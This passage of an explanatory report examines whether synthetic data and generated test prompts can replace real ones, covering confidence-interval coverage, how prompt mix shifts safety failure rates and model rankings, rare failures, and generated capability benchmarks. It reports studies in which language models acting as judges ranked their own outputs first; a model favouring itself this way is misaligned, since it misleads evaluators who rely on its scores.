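The reason is the extra uncertainty that the combining rule corrects for. When there is no effect in the population, estimates from single synthetic datasets vary around zero with a variance of about 2V, but ordinary software calculates the variance as V. The software reports a significant result when an estimate is more than 1.96 of these calculated standard errors from zero. That is only 1.39 true standard errors (1.96 ÷ √2), so chance alone produces a significant result about 17% of the time instead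 of the intended 5%.

Decruyenaere and colleagues then treated 45,222 American census records as a population and drew repeated samples of 5,000. For each sample they generated one synthetic dataset with Synthpop, a program for sequential synthesis, and one with CTGAN. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the population value.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average age, Synthpop | 83.5% | 95.0% |
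| Effect of age on income, Synthpop | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| Average age, CTGAN | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Effect of age on income, CTGAN | 59.4% | 77.2% |

The uncorrected result for average age with Synthpop is almost exactly what the calculation predicts, and the correction fixes it. The correction hardly helps for CTGAN. CTGAN's estimates of average age were only 1.6% too low on average, but they varied about 16 times as much as assumed in the software.

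Larger samples made this problem worse. In the simulated patients, the software underestimated CTGAN's standard error for average age by 46% with 50 records and by 79% with 5,000. The correction assumes that standard errors shrink in proportion to the square root of the sample size, as they normally do, but CTGAN's shrank more slowly. Decruyenaere and colleagues attribute this to neural network training, which optimizes overall fit and does not guarantee an accurate average or regression coefficient.

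They advise data holders to use parametric generators, which fit equations of a fixed form, if researchers will be testing hypotheses. El Emam and colleagues got good results from decision trees, which are not parametric, but they combined several datasets and examined one odds ratio per population. Their success may not extend to every analysis of data generated by decision trees.

In a later paper, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues adjust the synthetic records after generating them. To correct an average, they draw a very large sample from the generator and compare its average with the real data's average. If the real average age is 52 and the generator's is 55, they subtract three years from every synthetic age. Correcting a regression coefficient requires a more complicated adjustment of the outcome variable.

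With this adjustment, confidence intervals for averages had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. Intervals for a regression coefficient reached 95% coverage with one neural-network generator but fell short with CTGAN. The researchers also tried the method on a large stroke trial, using samples of 500 patients to estimate how aspirin affected the risk of death. Seven of the first 15 confidence intervals from ordinary synthetic data missed the true value, but none did after the adjustment.

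As with task-specific synthesis, the drawback is that whoever generates the data must know which analyses researchers will run.

### How far to trust the successes

Many of the favourable results come from people with a stake in the generator. Kapar and his co-author Marvin Wright helped develop adversarial random forests and wrote the software for them. One of Halilovic's co-authors works for MOSTLY AI, which made the generator they tested. In *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?* (2021), Azizi, Zheng and colleagues re-ran an analysis of bowel obstruction in 1,543 colon cancer patients and concluded that synthetic data can be a reasonable proxy for real trial data. Two of them worked at Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company. One of those two later worked on El Emam's simulation, which used the same trial and clinical question, so the two studies are not independent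 confirmations.

Having a stake in a generator does not make a researcher's results wrong. Kapar and colleagues compared their generator with five others and report that it had the best or joint-best balance of usefulness and privacy on four of six datasets and the second-best on the other two. El Emam and colleagues disclose that they had worked more with sequential synthesis than with CTGAN. Rosenblatt had helped develop one of the six generators his team compared, and it did not perform best.

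The least favorable results come from Decruyenaere and colleagues, who tested other people's generators. But they also used a harder test, checking whether synthetic data gave the right answer about a population rather than whether it matched one real dataset. Their independence from the generators' developers may therefore not be the only reason their results were worse.

*Can synthetic data accurately mimic oncology clinical trials?* reports that synthetic data preserved the direction, significance and approximate size of the results in all five trials tested. Demuth and colleagues (2025) report that synthetic data reproduced the primary and secondary results of multiple sclerosis trials. But researchers may be less likely to publish a re-run that fails, and these reports can't show how many failed re-runs went unpublished.

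Re-runs are also more likely to succeed because they start from claims that researchers found in real data and considered worth publishing. Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect false discoveries, which are associations that someone would have found only in the synthetic data. These could be common. A researcher who tests 20 associations that do not exist in the population should expect one false positive from real data, but about three from a single synthetic dataset analysed without correction, even if the generator is unbiased.

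## Why matching single statistics can change a ranking or a verdict

As the health re-runs showed, synthetic data can resemble the original overall and still get a particular result wrong. In *Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High-Performance Sport*, Warmenhoven, Impellizzeri and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to generate synthetic records for 34 professional footballers. All seven versions resembled the original data well, but two reproduced its result on training load and injury better than the other five.

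A set of test prompts can go wrong in the same way. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens and how large the error can be.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into types, such as direct questions about medicines. A model's failure rate over the whole set is then:

failure rate = sum over all prompt types of (share of prompts × failure probability)

The failure probability is how often the model fails on prompts of that type. The shares depend on the prompt set and the failure probabilities depend on the model, so changing the mix of prompts can change the failure rate even if the model's behavior stays the same. Survey researchers use the same sum. In *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021) write a population's average answer as the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the population times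 its average answer.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the idea to safety scores, multiplying the share of harmful requests a model did not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. One open model, DeepSeek LLM Chat 67B, did not refuse 58% of the test prompts about sexual content and 34% of those about self-harm. Requests for sexual content are far more common in real use, so the model's estimated failures were about 340 times more frequent for sexual content than for self-harm.

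This weighting left the ranking of models unchanged. Within one category, the ranking always stays the same because the calculation multiplies every model's rate by the same number. But weighting can change a ranking based on a total over several categories, since the weights determine which model's weaknesses count most.

### When the marginals are enough

Take prompts with two features: the topic, which is medicines or weapons, and the framing, which is a direct question or a request for a story. In both the real and the synthetic set, half of the prompts concern each topic and half use each framing. The combinations differ:

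| | Real share | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, direct | 40% | 25% |
| Medicines, story | 10% | 25% |
| Weapons, direct | 10% | 25% |
| Weapons, story | 40% | 25% |

Real users in this example mostly ask about medicines directly and about weapons through stories. The generator chose topic and framing independently.

The difference does no harm if each feature has its own separate effect on failures. Suppose a model fails on 2% of direct questions about medicines. Asking about weapons adds 6 percentage points whatever the framing, and asking for a story adds 4 points whatever the topic. Going down the table, the failure probabilities are 2%, 6%, 8% and 12%, which gives:

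- real rate = 0.4 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% + 0.1 × 8% + 0.4 × 12% = 7%
- synthetic rate = 0.25 × (2% + 6% + 8% + 12%) = 7%

The two rates agree because the sum can be rearranged so that each part depends on only one feature:

failure rate = 2% + (share about weapons × 6%) + (share asking for a story × 4%)

Both shares in this formula are marginals, and each is 50% in both sets. The same rearrangement works for any number of features, so matching the marginals is enough if the failure probability is a baseline plus a separate effect for each matched feature.

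Pollsters depend on this condition when they use raking, which weights respondents so that, for example, the shares of women and graduates both match the population. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that raking implicitly assumes additive effects. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021), a paper on comparing treatment groups, shows that exactly matching the marginals removes the bias when the condition holds, but adds that researchers seldom believe it does.

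The condition is also stricter than it may sound. Suppose asking for a story doubles the failure probability for both topics, from 2% to 4% for medicines and from 8% to 16% for weapons. The proportional effect is the same, but the framing adds 2 percentage points for medicines and 8 for weapons, so the effects are not additive. In this example, the real failure rate is 8.4% and the synthetic rate is 7.5%.

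### How the order and both verdicts can reverse

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another. Strong interactions can badly distort an evaluation, as two invented models illustrate. Model A fails on 20% of stories about weapons and never fails otherwise. Model B never fails on the two common combinations of features but fails on 16% of prompts in each of the two unusual ones.

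| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, direct | 0% | 0% |
| Medicines, story | 0% | 16% |
| Weapons, direct | 0% | 16% |
| Weapons, story | 20% | 0% |
| **Failure rate on real prompts** | 0.4 × 20% = 8% | 0.2 × 16% = 3.2% |
| **Failure rate on synthetic prompts** | 0.25 × 20% = 5% | 0.5 × 16% = 8% |

A fails two and a half times as often as B on real prompts, but B looks worse on synthetic ones. If the limit is a 6% failure rate, A should be rejected and B accepted, but the synthetic results lead to the opposite verdicts. An evaluator who compared the topics and framings of the two sets separately would find a perfect match both times.

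The size of each error follows from the shares. The two common combinations each lose 15 percentage points in the synthetic set, and the two unusual ones each gain 15. The change in a model's failure rate is therefore:

change = 0.15 × (failure probabilities in the two unusual combinations − failure probabilities in the two common ones)

The change in the rate is 0.15 × (0 − 20) = −3 points for A and 0.15 × (32 − 0) = +4.8 points for B. For the earlier model with additive effects, the term in brackets is (6 + 8) − (2 + 12) = 0, so its rate did not change.

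A ranking can stay the same despite interactions if they affect both models equally. If two models each scored 3 points lower on the synthetic set, the gap between them would not change, but either one might fall below the limit.

Generators that protect privacy are prone to this kind of error. Rosenblatt and colleagues explain that a generator that divides its privacy allowance evenly among single features will reproduce each feature well but combine them unreliably. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they compare treatments from separate trials without all the patient records. They have to assume how the patients' characteristics combine, and *Parametric G‐computation for compatible indirect treatment comparisons with limited individual patient data* warns that this assumption may be wrong.

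Interactions also contributed to polling errors in the 2016 US presidential election, when many state polls, particularly in the Upper Midwest, predicted the wrong winner. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributed these errors to a late swing to Donald Trump, wrong estimates of who would vote, and a failure to adjust for education, especially among white voters. A poll can include the right shares of white people, people without a degree and Midwesterners, yet still include too few white Midwesterners without a degree.

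Matching every combination of characteristics removes the bias whatever the interactions, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ben-Michael and colleagues used eight characteristics of voters, which gave 12,347 combinations for a poll of 2,062 people. The combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Ten yes-or-no features of a prompt would give 1,024 combinations, so a set of 1,000 prompts could not cover them all. As a compromise, Ben-Michael and colleagues match the marginals exactly and the combinations approximately, giving priority to the simpler combinations.

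Evaluators can generate more prompts of any type and then weight the results, whereas pollsters cannot invent a respondent to fill an empty group. In the example, counting each prompt from a common combination 1.6 times and each from an unusual one 0.4 times gives the correct rates of 8% and 3.2%. However, the evaluator needs to know how common each combination is among real prompts to choose these weights.

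### A limit on how far a rate can move

The total variation distance measures how much two sets of shares differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is also the share of prompts that would have to change type to turn one set into the other. In the example, it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.3.

This distance limits how far a failure rate can move:

largest possible change = total variation distance × (highest failure probability − lowest failure probability)

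A model's overall failure rate changes most when every prompt that changes type goes from the type on which the model fails least to the type on which it fails most, or the reverse. For A, the largest possible change is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, and the actual change was 3. For B, it is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 points, which was also the actual change, because every prompt that changed type went from a type on which B never fails to one on which it fails 16% of the time.

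The distance can be large even when all the marginals match. Suppose real users always asked about medicines directly and about weapons through stories, while the generator did the opposite. If each topic made up half of both the real and the synthetic prompts, all the marginals would match, but the distance would be 1, its maximum.

A verdict is certain to hold if the largest possible change in the model's failure rate is smaller than the gap between its real rate and the limit. A's real rate is 2 points above the 6% limit and its failure probabilities span 20 points, so its verdict will hold if the total variation distance is below 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. B's real rate is 2.8 points below the limit and its failure probabilities span 16 points, so its verdict will hold if the distance is below 2.8 ÷ 16 = 0.175.

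To check a ranking, the evaluator applies the same rule to the difference between the two models' failure probabilities. A's probability minus B's ranges from −16 to +20 points, a span of 36. The real gap between the models is 4.8 points, so their order is certain to hold if the distance is below 4.8 ÷ 36, or about 0.13. At a distance of 0.12, A would still rank as the worse model but might pass the 6% limit. With other models, the ranking could change more easily than the verdict, for instance when both models' failure rates are far below the limit and nearly equal.

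These are worst-case limits, and a set with a much larger distance may do no harm, as with the model with additive effects. The limits also assume that, within each type, the model fails equally often on real and synthetic prompts. If the generated stories about weapons were clumsier than real ones and A failed on them less often as a result, its overall failure rate could fall further than the formula allows.

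### Close models change places first

Two models keep their order as long as the gap between their scores is larger than the change in that gap. Reversals should therefore be most common among models with similar scores, as several studies have found.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares rankings of six models under 12 versions of the judge's instructions. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.89, so fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order on average. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and most reversals were among the four in between. The models' responses stayed the same throughout, so the study shows which rankings are fragile but not how much a different set of prompts would change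 them.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests 15 models with three versions of its prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. Some models still moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, but the top and bottom groups did not mix.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) is closer to the problem of synthetic prompts because it varies the mix of questions. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions using four methods, two of which copied the mix of subjects in existing tests. Across the four methods, the average accuracy of a typical model varied by 3.39 percentage points on English questions. The 15 models stayed in roughly the same order, but individual models changed places.

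Their results by subject help explain why. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five points, the median overall difference was 1.24 points. Within individual subjects, the same pairs typically differed by 4.70 points. If one model is several points better at science and the other is several points better at art, the mix of questions can decide which scores higher overall. Of all pairs, 29.5% changed order between science questions and those on art and sports.

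The mix of questions can also affect which model a buyer chooses. When the researchers selected questions to suit a legal chatbot, a different model came first than on their general-purpose mix. An earlier study, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), found that changing the weights of a benchmark's existing questions could move a model five places in the ranking.

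A lead of one or two points on a synthetic set is therefore weak evidence that a model would also lead on real prompts.

### Features that nobody matched

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator has sorted prompts by every feature that matters. Length, topic and vocabulary are easy to measure, but a user's intent, the ambiguity of a request, and whether the user will keep trying after a refusal are harder to determine. A synthetic set could match every combination of length, topic and vocabulary and still give the wrong failure rate. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) gives a similar warning about raking, which can fail if the matched characteristics do not fully account for who ends up in the sample.

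Generated prompts can match real ones in word frequency and average length but differ in how many have a harmful aim. Suppose 10% of real prompts about medicines come from people who want to hurt someone, and a model fails on half of such prompts and none of the others. Its failure rate on the topic is 5%. If 40% of the generated prompts have a harmful aim, its failure rate on the generated set is 20%.

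Combining results from ambiguous and clear questions can hide a problem. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. The combined results showed no sign of this, but when the researchers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones, they found that the models had become significantly worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. An evaluation set generated with mostly clear questions would not reveal this.

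Persistence matters because each attempt gives the model another chance to fail. If a model fails on 2% of independent attempts, a user who tries five times has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵). A single-message test would measure only the 2%. Collections of real conversations can also contain too few long exchanges. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and about 67% had no more than two user messages.

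Even features that seem trivial can change a ranking. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single small change to the prompts, such as adding typos or extra spaces, altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Adding quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most.

An unmatched feature is harmless if it has no effect on failures, or if it is equally common in both sets within each type of prompt. An evaluator who has only the marginals can learn about the first condition only by testing models, and cannot check the second.

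### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. If a model fails on 3 of every 100,000 prompts, the probability that a random set of 1,000 contains no failures is:

(1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

A real set and a synthetic set of this size would both show no failures about 94% of the time. Their agreement would be almost no evidence that the synthetic set was good. Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000 is about the size needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

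This also affects rankings. Suppose a second model fails ten times as often, on 30 of every 100,000 prompts. If an evaluator tests each model on 1,000 random prompts, there is a 72% chance that neither fails and the two appear equally safe.

Chance can also change a verdict when a model is close to the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.08% should get AILuminate's top grade, but it would fail more than the 12 times allowed in about 17% of random sets of 12,000 prompts, even if the prompts had exactly the right mix.

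A low failure rate can still mean many failures once a model is deployed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast typical test sets of hundreds or thousands of prompts with the billions that deployed models receive each day. At 3 failures per 100,000 prompts, a billion prompts would produce 30,000 failures.

Generators can make the problem worse by leaving out rare types of prompt, much as some synthetic health data left out rare conditions. Suppose a model fails only on one type of prompt, which makes up 1 in 1,000 real prompts, and fails on 3% of those, for an overall failure rate of 3 per 100,000. If a generator never writes that type but otherwise matches the real prompts, the total variation distance between real and synthetic prompts is only 0.001. The measured failure rate would still fall to zero, and the model would wrongly pass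 a limit of 1 per 100,000.

An evaluator who knows about the unusual type can test it separately. A set of 1,000 such prompts should produce about 30 failures, and multiplying that 3% failure rate by the type's real share of 1 in 1,000 gives the correct overall rate. If the evaluator thought the type made up 1 in 100 real prompts, however, the estimate would be ten times too high. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest a similar approach for catastrophic failures that might occur once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss.

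Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test. They estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, including prompts that have not yet caused one, and use the highest estimates to predict the worst cases in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method can make up for a test set that is too small, but it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, so a synthetic set with the wrong mix would still lead to the wrong forecast.

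## Whether generated capability tests rank models as human-written ones do

Generated capability tests often rank models in roughly the same order as human-written tests when the models clearly differ in ability, but they are less reliable when the models are similar. Most are also easier than the human-written originals, so models score too high on them. The published comparisons cover subjects such as reading comprehension, academic knowledge, programming and library cataloguing. None covers dangerous knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about the capability questions that safety evaluators ask.

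### How models write and filter the questions

Some generators start from a document. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), a program splits a text such as a textbook into sections, and a model lists the topics in each section. The model then writes one difficult question per topic, with the correct answer and an explanation. The explanation is not part of the test and serves only to guard against wrong answers. Because the model can read the text, it can write questions it might not be able to answer from memory. *YourBench* (2025) also works from documents. Its instructions include suggested question types, such as counterfactual or false-premise, and a rule to skip passages that contain only advertising or stray links.

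Other generators start from a description of the task, sometimes with a few sample questions. One is BenchMaker, introduced in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025). A language model lists attributes a question could have, such as topic, and several possible values for each. The program picks a random combination of values, and the model writes a question to fit.

A generator can also imitate an existing benchmark. *BenchBench* (2026) extracts an outline of subjects from a human-written benchmark and sets quotas for the new questions. These methods match topic and format, and sometimes difficulty level, but in BenchBench the difficulty level is only the generator's own label.

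Filtering removes bad questions. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two reading tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about quantities). The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed automatic checks. For DROP, a question had to draw on more than one part of the passage and need no outside knowledge. The share of valid DROP questions rose from 25% with an early prompt and no such checks to 88.7% with the final version. For CondaQA, it rose from 37.5% to 72.8%.

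A valid generated question may be easier than a human-written one, and people who judge quality may not notice the difference. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare generated and human-written items, and they often preferred the generated ones. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated generated science benchmarks above human-curated ones, but those two models had written the generated ones. Neither result shows that the generated tests rank models correctly.

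### Where the order holds

Majurski and Matuszek used 12 datasets in which each human-written question comes with a passage. They had 13 models write new questions from the same passages, then gave the human-written and generated tests to the same 13 models. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They compared the scores with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores on one test rise in a straight line with those on the other.

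| Question writer | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Score correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

With 13 models, a rank correlation of 0.92 means a typical model moved about one and a half places. At 0.75, it moved two to three places.

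The 0.92 figure is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of 13 question writers and an evaluator would not know in advance which would be best. The rankings also use each model's average over all 12 datasets, which evens out errors on individual ones. Many of the human questions made no sense without their passages, so Majurski and Matuszek had Llama-4-Maverick rewrite them and supply wrong answers for the multiple-choice version. The reference set may therefore share some of that model's style, which could give its own questions an advantage, although they report that other rewriters gave nearly the same results.

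Majurski and Matuszek conclude that none of their findings depends on the question format. But the rank correlation was lower on open-ended questions for 10 of the 13 writers, so a good result on multiple-choice questions may not hold for open-ended ones.

They also recreated six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of academic knowledge, using only open textbooks. The rank correlation between models' scores on the recreated and original versions was 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had the right answer.

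Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, found similar agreement with a different kind of test. Language models write new documents to fit library labels such as subject, genre and audience, and the models under test have to recover the labels, rather than answer questions taken from existing documents. Bommarito tested 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. On subject classification, SHELF's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of digitised books, and 0.77 with the ranking on real catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-written collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other.

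SHELF draws subject, genre and audience independently, so it includes combinations that few libraries hold, such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. The ranking held even though this mix of combinations was deliberately unrealistic. This suggests that unusual combinations did not strongly favour particular models, at least on subject labels, the only ones Bommarito could check against real collections. The result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96 for the comparison with catalogue records.

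Generated questions can also help engineers choose settings. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared four search settings for retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents and give the most relevant passages to a language model. The study used four datasets, with about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions per dataset. How well the two sets of questions agreed in ranking the settings depended on the scoring method. With a measure of word overlap, Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.84.

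This was a fairly easy test, because the settings differed mainly in how many passages the system retrieved, and retrieving more usually gave better answers. Agreement was close to zero on one measure of how well the search ranks passages. Each generated question came from a single document and could usually be answered from one passage, while people's questions often needed several.

### Where the order breaks down

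van Elburg and colleagues then kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models. Agreement between the human and generated questions was much lower, and on some datasets and measures the order was partly reversed.

They suggest two possible causes but did not test them separately. One is that answering the generated questions was a different task from answering the human-written ones. People's questions were often general or vague, such as how many state parks there are in Virginia, which depends on the year. A generated question from the same dataset asked which award an actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. A model that handles precise questions well may be worse at vague ones. In another dataset, by contrast, the human-written questions had answers of about four words copied from the text, while the generated ones called for a longer explanation.

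The other possible cause is style. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers, and several of the measures give higher scores to answers that resemble the reference, which could favor models that write like GPT-4o. This would not have affected the comparison of search settings in the same way, because all four settings used the same language model.

Gill and colleagues' two tests show how much the outcome can vary even with the same generator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

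| Target model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated and human-written versions of DROP rank the models in the same order. On CondaQA, six of the ten pairs of models change places, and GPT-4o goes from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. Rankings are less secure when scores are close, and the models' scores covered 11 points on the human version of CondaQA, compared with 24 on DROP. Chance may have contributed, because the samples were small.

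Rankings also changed in a small test of emotional support. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compares three models' scores on synthetic conversations with their scores on 30 human ones, in which each model replied to messages that a person had originally written to a human supporter. All three scored lower on the human conversations, and two of them swapped places in the ranking.

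In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents the harder task of building cheap substitutes for two expensive programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 software problems) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). Each agent had up to 16 hours to write about 50 short tasks and a program to grade them. The agents could see how seven models had performed on the original benchmark and revise their tests until the rankings matched. Zhu and colleagues kept three other models hidden from the agents, then collected new answers from all ten.

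Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that a generated test puts in the right order. Guessing would get about 50%. The ten generated tests scored between 40.5% and 68.9%, and only five did better than guessing.

| Test builder | Original benchmark | All pairs | Pairs of visible models | Pairs with a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 69% | 62% | 75% |
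| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 62% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | SWE-bench | 60% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 41% | 70% | 14% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test reached 70% agreement on the seven visible models but was wrong about most comparisons that involved a hidden model. An evaluator who checked only the visible models would have missed this. Claude-Opus-4.7 did much better on hidden models, but its substitute for SWE-bench gave all three the same score, so it could not rank them against each other.

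Zhu and colleagues report one test per agent and benchmark, and ten models make at most 45 pairs, so small differences between the agents mean little. The poor overall results are still informative because the agents had the correct ranking of seven models, which is more help than most generators get. But they had to replace long programming jobs with short tasks, a bigger change than writing new questions about the same passage.

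### Whether a generator favours its own family

A generated test may give an advantage to the model that wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Silencer* with seven generators. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this relative score on the model's own test and on a human-written one. On average, it was 0.103 higher on the model's own maths test and 0.058 higher on its own language test. If the reference models averaged 60%, the advantage in maths would be about six percentage points.

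Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and the grader marks the wrong answer correct. Yuan and colleagues estimate that these repeated mistakes account for 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language understanding, with the choice of topics and the style of writing making up the rest. They reduced the bias by having the models check each other's answers, rephrase each other's questions and pool the results. Across their experiments, this raised the average correlation between scores on the generated tests and scores on human-written ones from 0.655 to 0.833.

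Bias can also come from the judge. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and judge the translations. A model that both wrote the texts and judged the translations always ranked itself first. Claude's average rank was 1.12 in its own test, 1.56 in Gemini's and 1.78 in GPT-4.1's, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

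Xu and colleagues separated the two sources of bias by replacing the judge with an independent scoring program. For all three models, the advantage from writing the texts was smaller than the advantage from writing and judging combined. Claude's fell from 0.55 of a rank to 0.09. The advantage from writing was also small when the models wrote in English, where their texts were more varied. In a separate test with ordinary English chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias towards themselves, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 of a place higher than the others did. The three models ranked weaker open models much more consistently than they ranked each other.

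There is less evidence that a generator helps other models from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges do not, but that study covers only judging. Bommarito had four language models classify SHELF's documents and compared each model's accuracy on documents from its own family with its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on own-family documents ranged from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher.

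Gill and colleagues' results are just as mixed. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 14 and 11 points higher on the CondaQA questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote than on the human-written ones, and these gains were larger than Llama's and Qwen's. But GPT-4-Turbo itself gained only three points, and Llama gained the most on DROP.

### Why a limit can look crossed when the order is right

Easier questions can put more models above a fixed limit without changing their ranking, as on DROP. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores above 65. Only o3-mini scores above 65 on the human-written questions, but all five models do on the generated ones.

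A standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how this happens. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The table shows the expected scores of two invented models, with abilities of 0 and 0.5, as the test questions get easier. In this example, every question on the human-written test has a difficulty of 0.

| Difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
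|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| −1.5 | 82% | 88% | 6 points |
| −4 | 98% | 99% | 0.7 points |

The stronger model stays ahead, but at a difficulty of −1.5 both models exceed a 75% limit that neither should. At −4, the gap between them is so small that, even with 1,000 questions, the weaker model would equal or beat the stronger one by chance about one time in ten.

gpt-4.1-mini's questions had this problem in Majurski and Matuszek's study. It wrote very long questions, and nearly every model got almost all of them right. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helped the models find the answer. The rank correlation was still 0.75, but scores near 100% tell an evaluator almost nothing about whether a model is above a limit.

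Other comparisons show the same inflation. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests how well models mark maths solutions. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right mark to 67.6% of model-written solutions but only 37.7% of students' solutions. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 51.6% and 33.9%. Gemini scored higher on both sets, but both models would meet a 50% requirement on the model-written solutions and neither would on the students' solutions.

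On SHELF's subject task, 21 embedding models averaged 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.43 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.52 on the catalogue records. Label words in the text explain little of this difference. SHELF's generated documents mentioned their own subject labels about three times as often as the Gutenberg passages did, but removing those words lowered the SHELF average by only about 0.03.

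Generated tests can be too easy or too hard. In Zhu and colleagues' study, seven of the ten tests gave scores that were too high on average, and three gave scores that were too low. The test that ranked models best, Claude-Opus-4.7's substitute for Terminal-Bench, underestimated their scores by 21 percentage points. Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, because a model that should trigger safeguards could appear to be below the limit.

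A high score correlation does not rule out either error, so an evaluator has to compare the scores themselves. If a generated test added 20 points to every model's score, the Pearson correlation would still be 1.

One possible remedy is to run some models on both versions and subtract the average difference from the generated scores. On DROP, the generated scores are 20.8 points too high on average. Subtracting this leaves o3-mini at 70.1 and the next model at 64.0, so all five verdicts at a limit of 65 are correct. But this fails on CondaQA, where the gains range from 0.4 to 14.3 points. With a limit of 75%, the uncorrected generated scores give the wrong verdict on three of the five models, and subtracting the average gain of 6.8 points increases the number of wrong verdicts to four.

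## Whether generated safety prompts rank models as existing safety tests do

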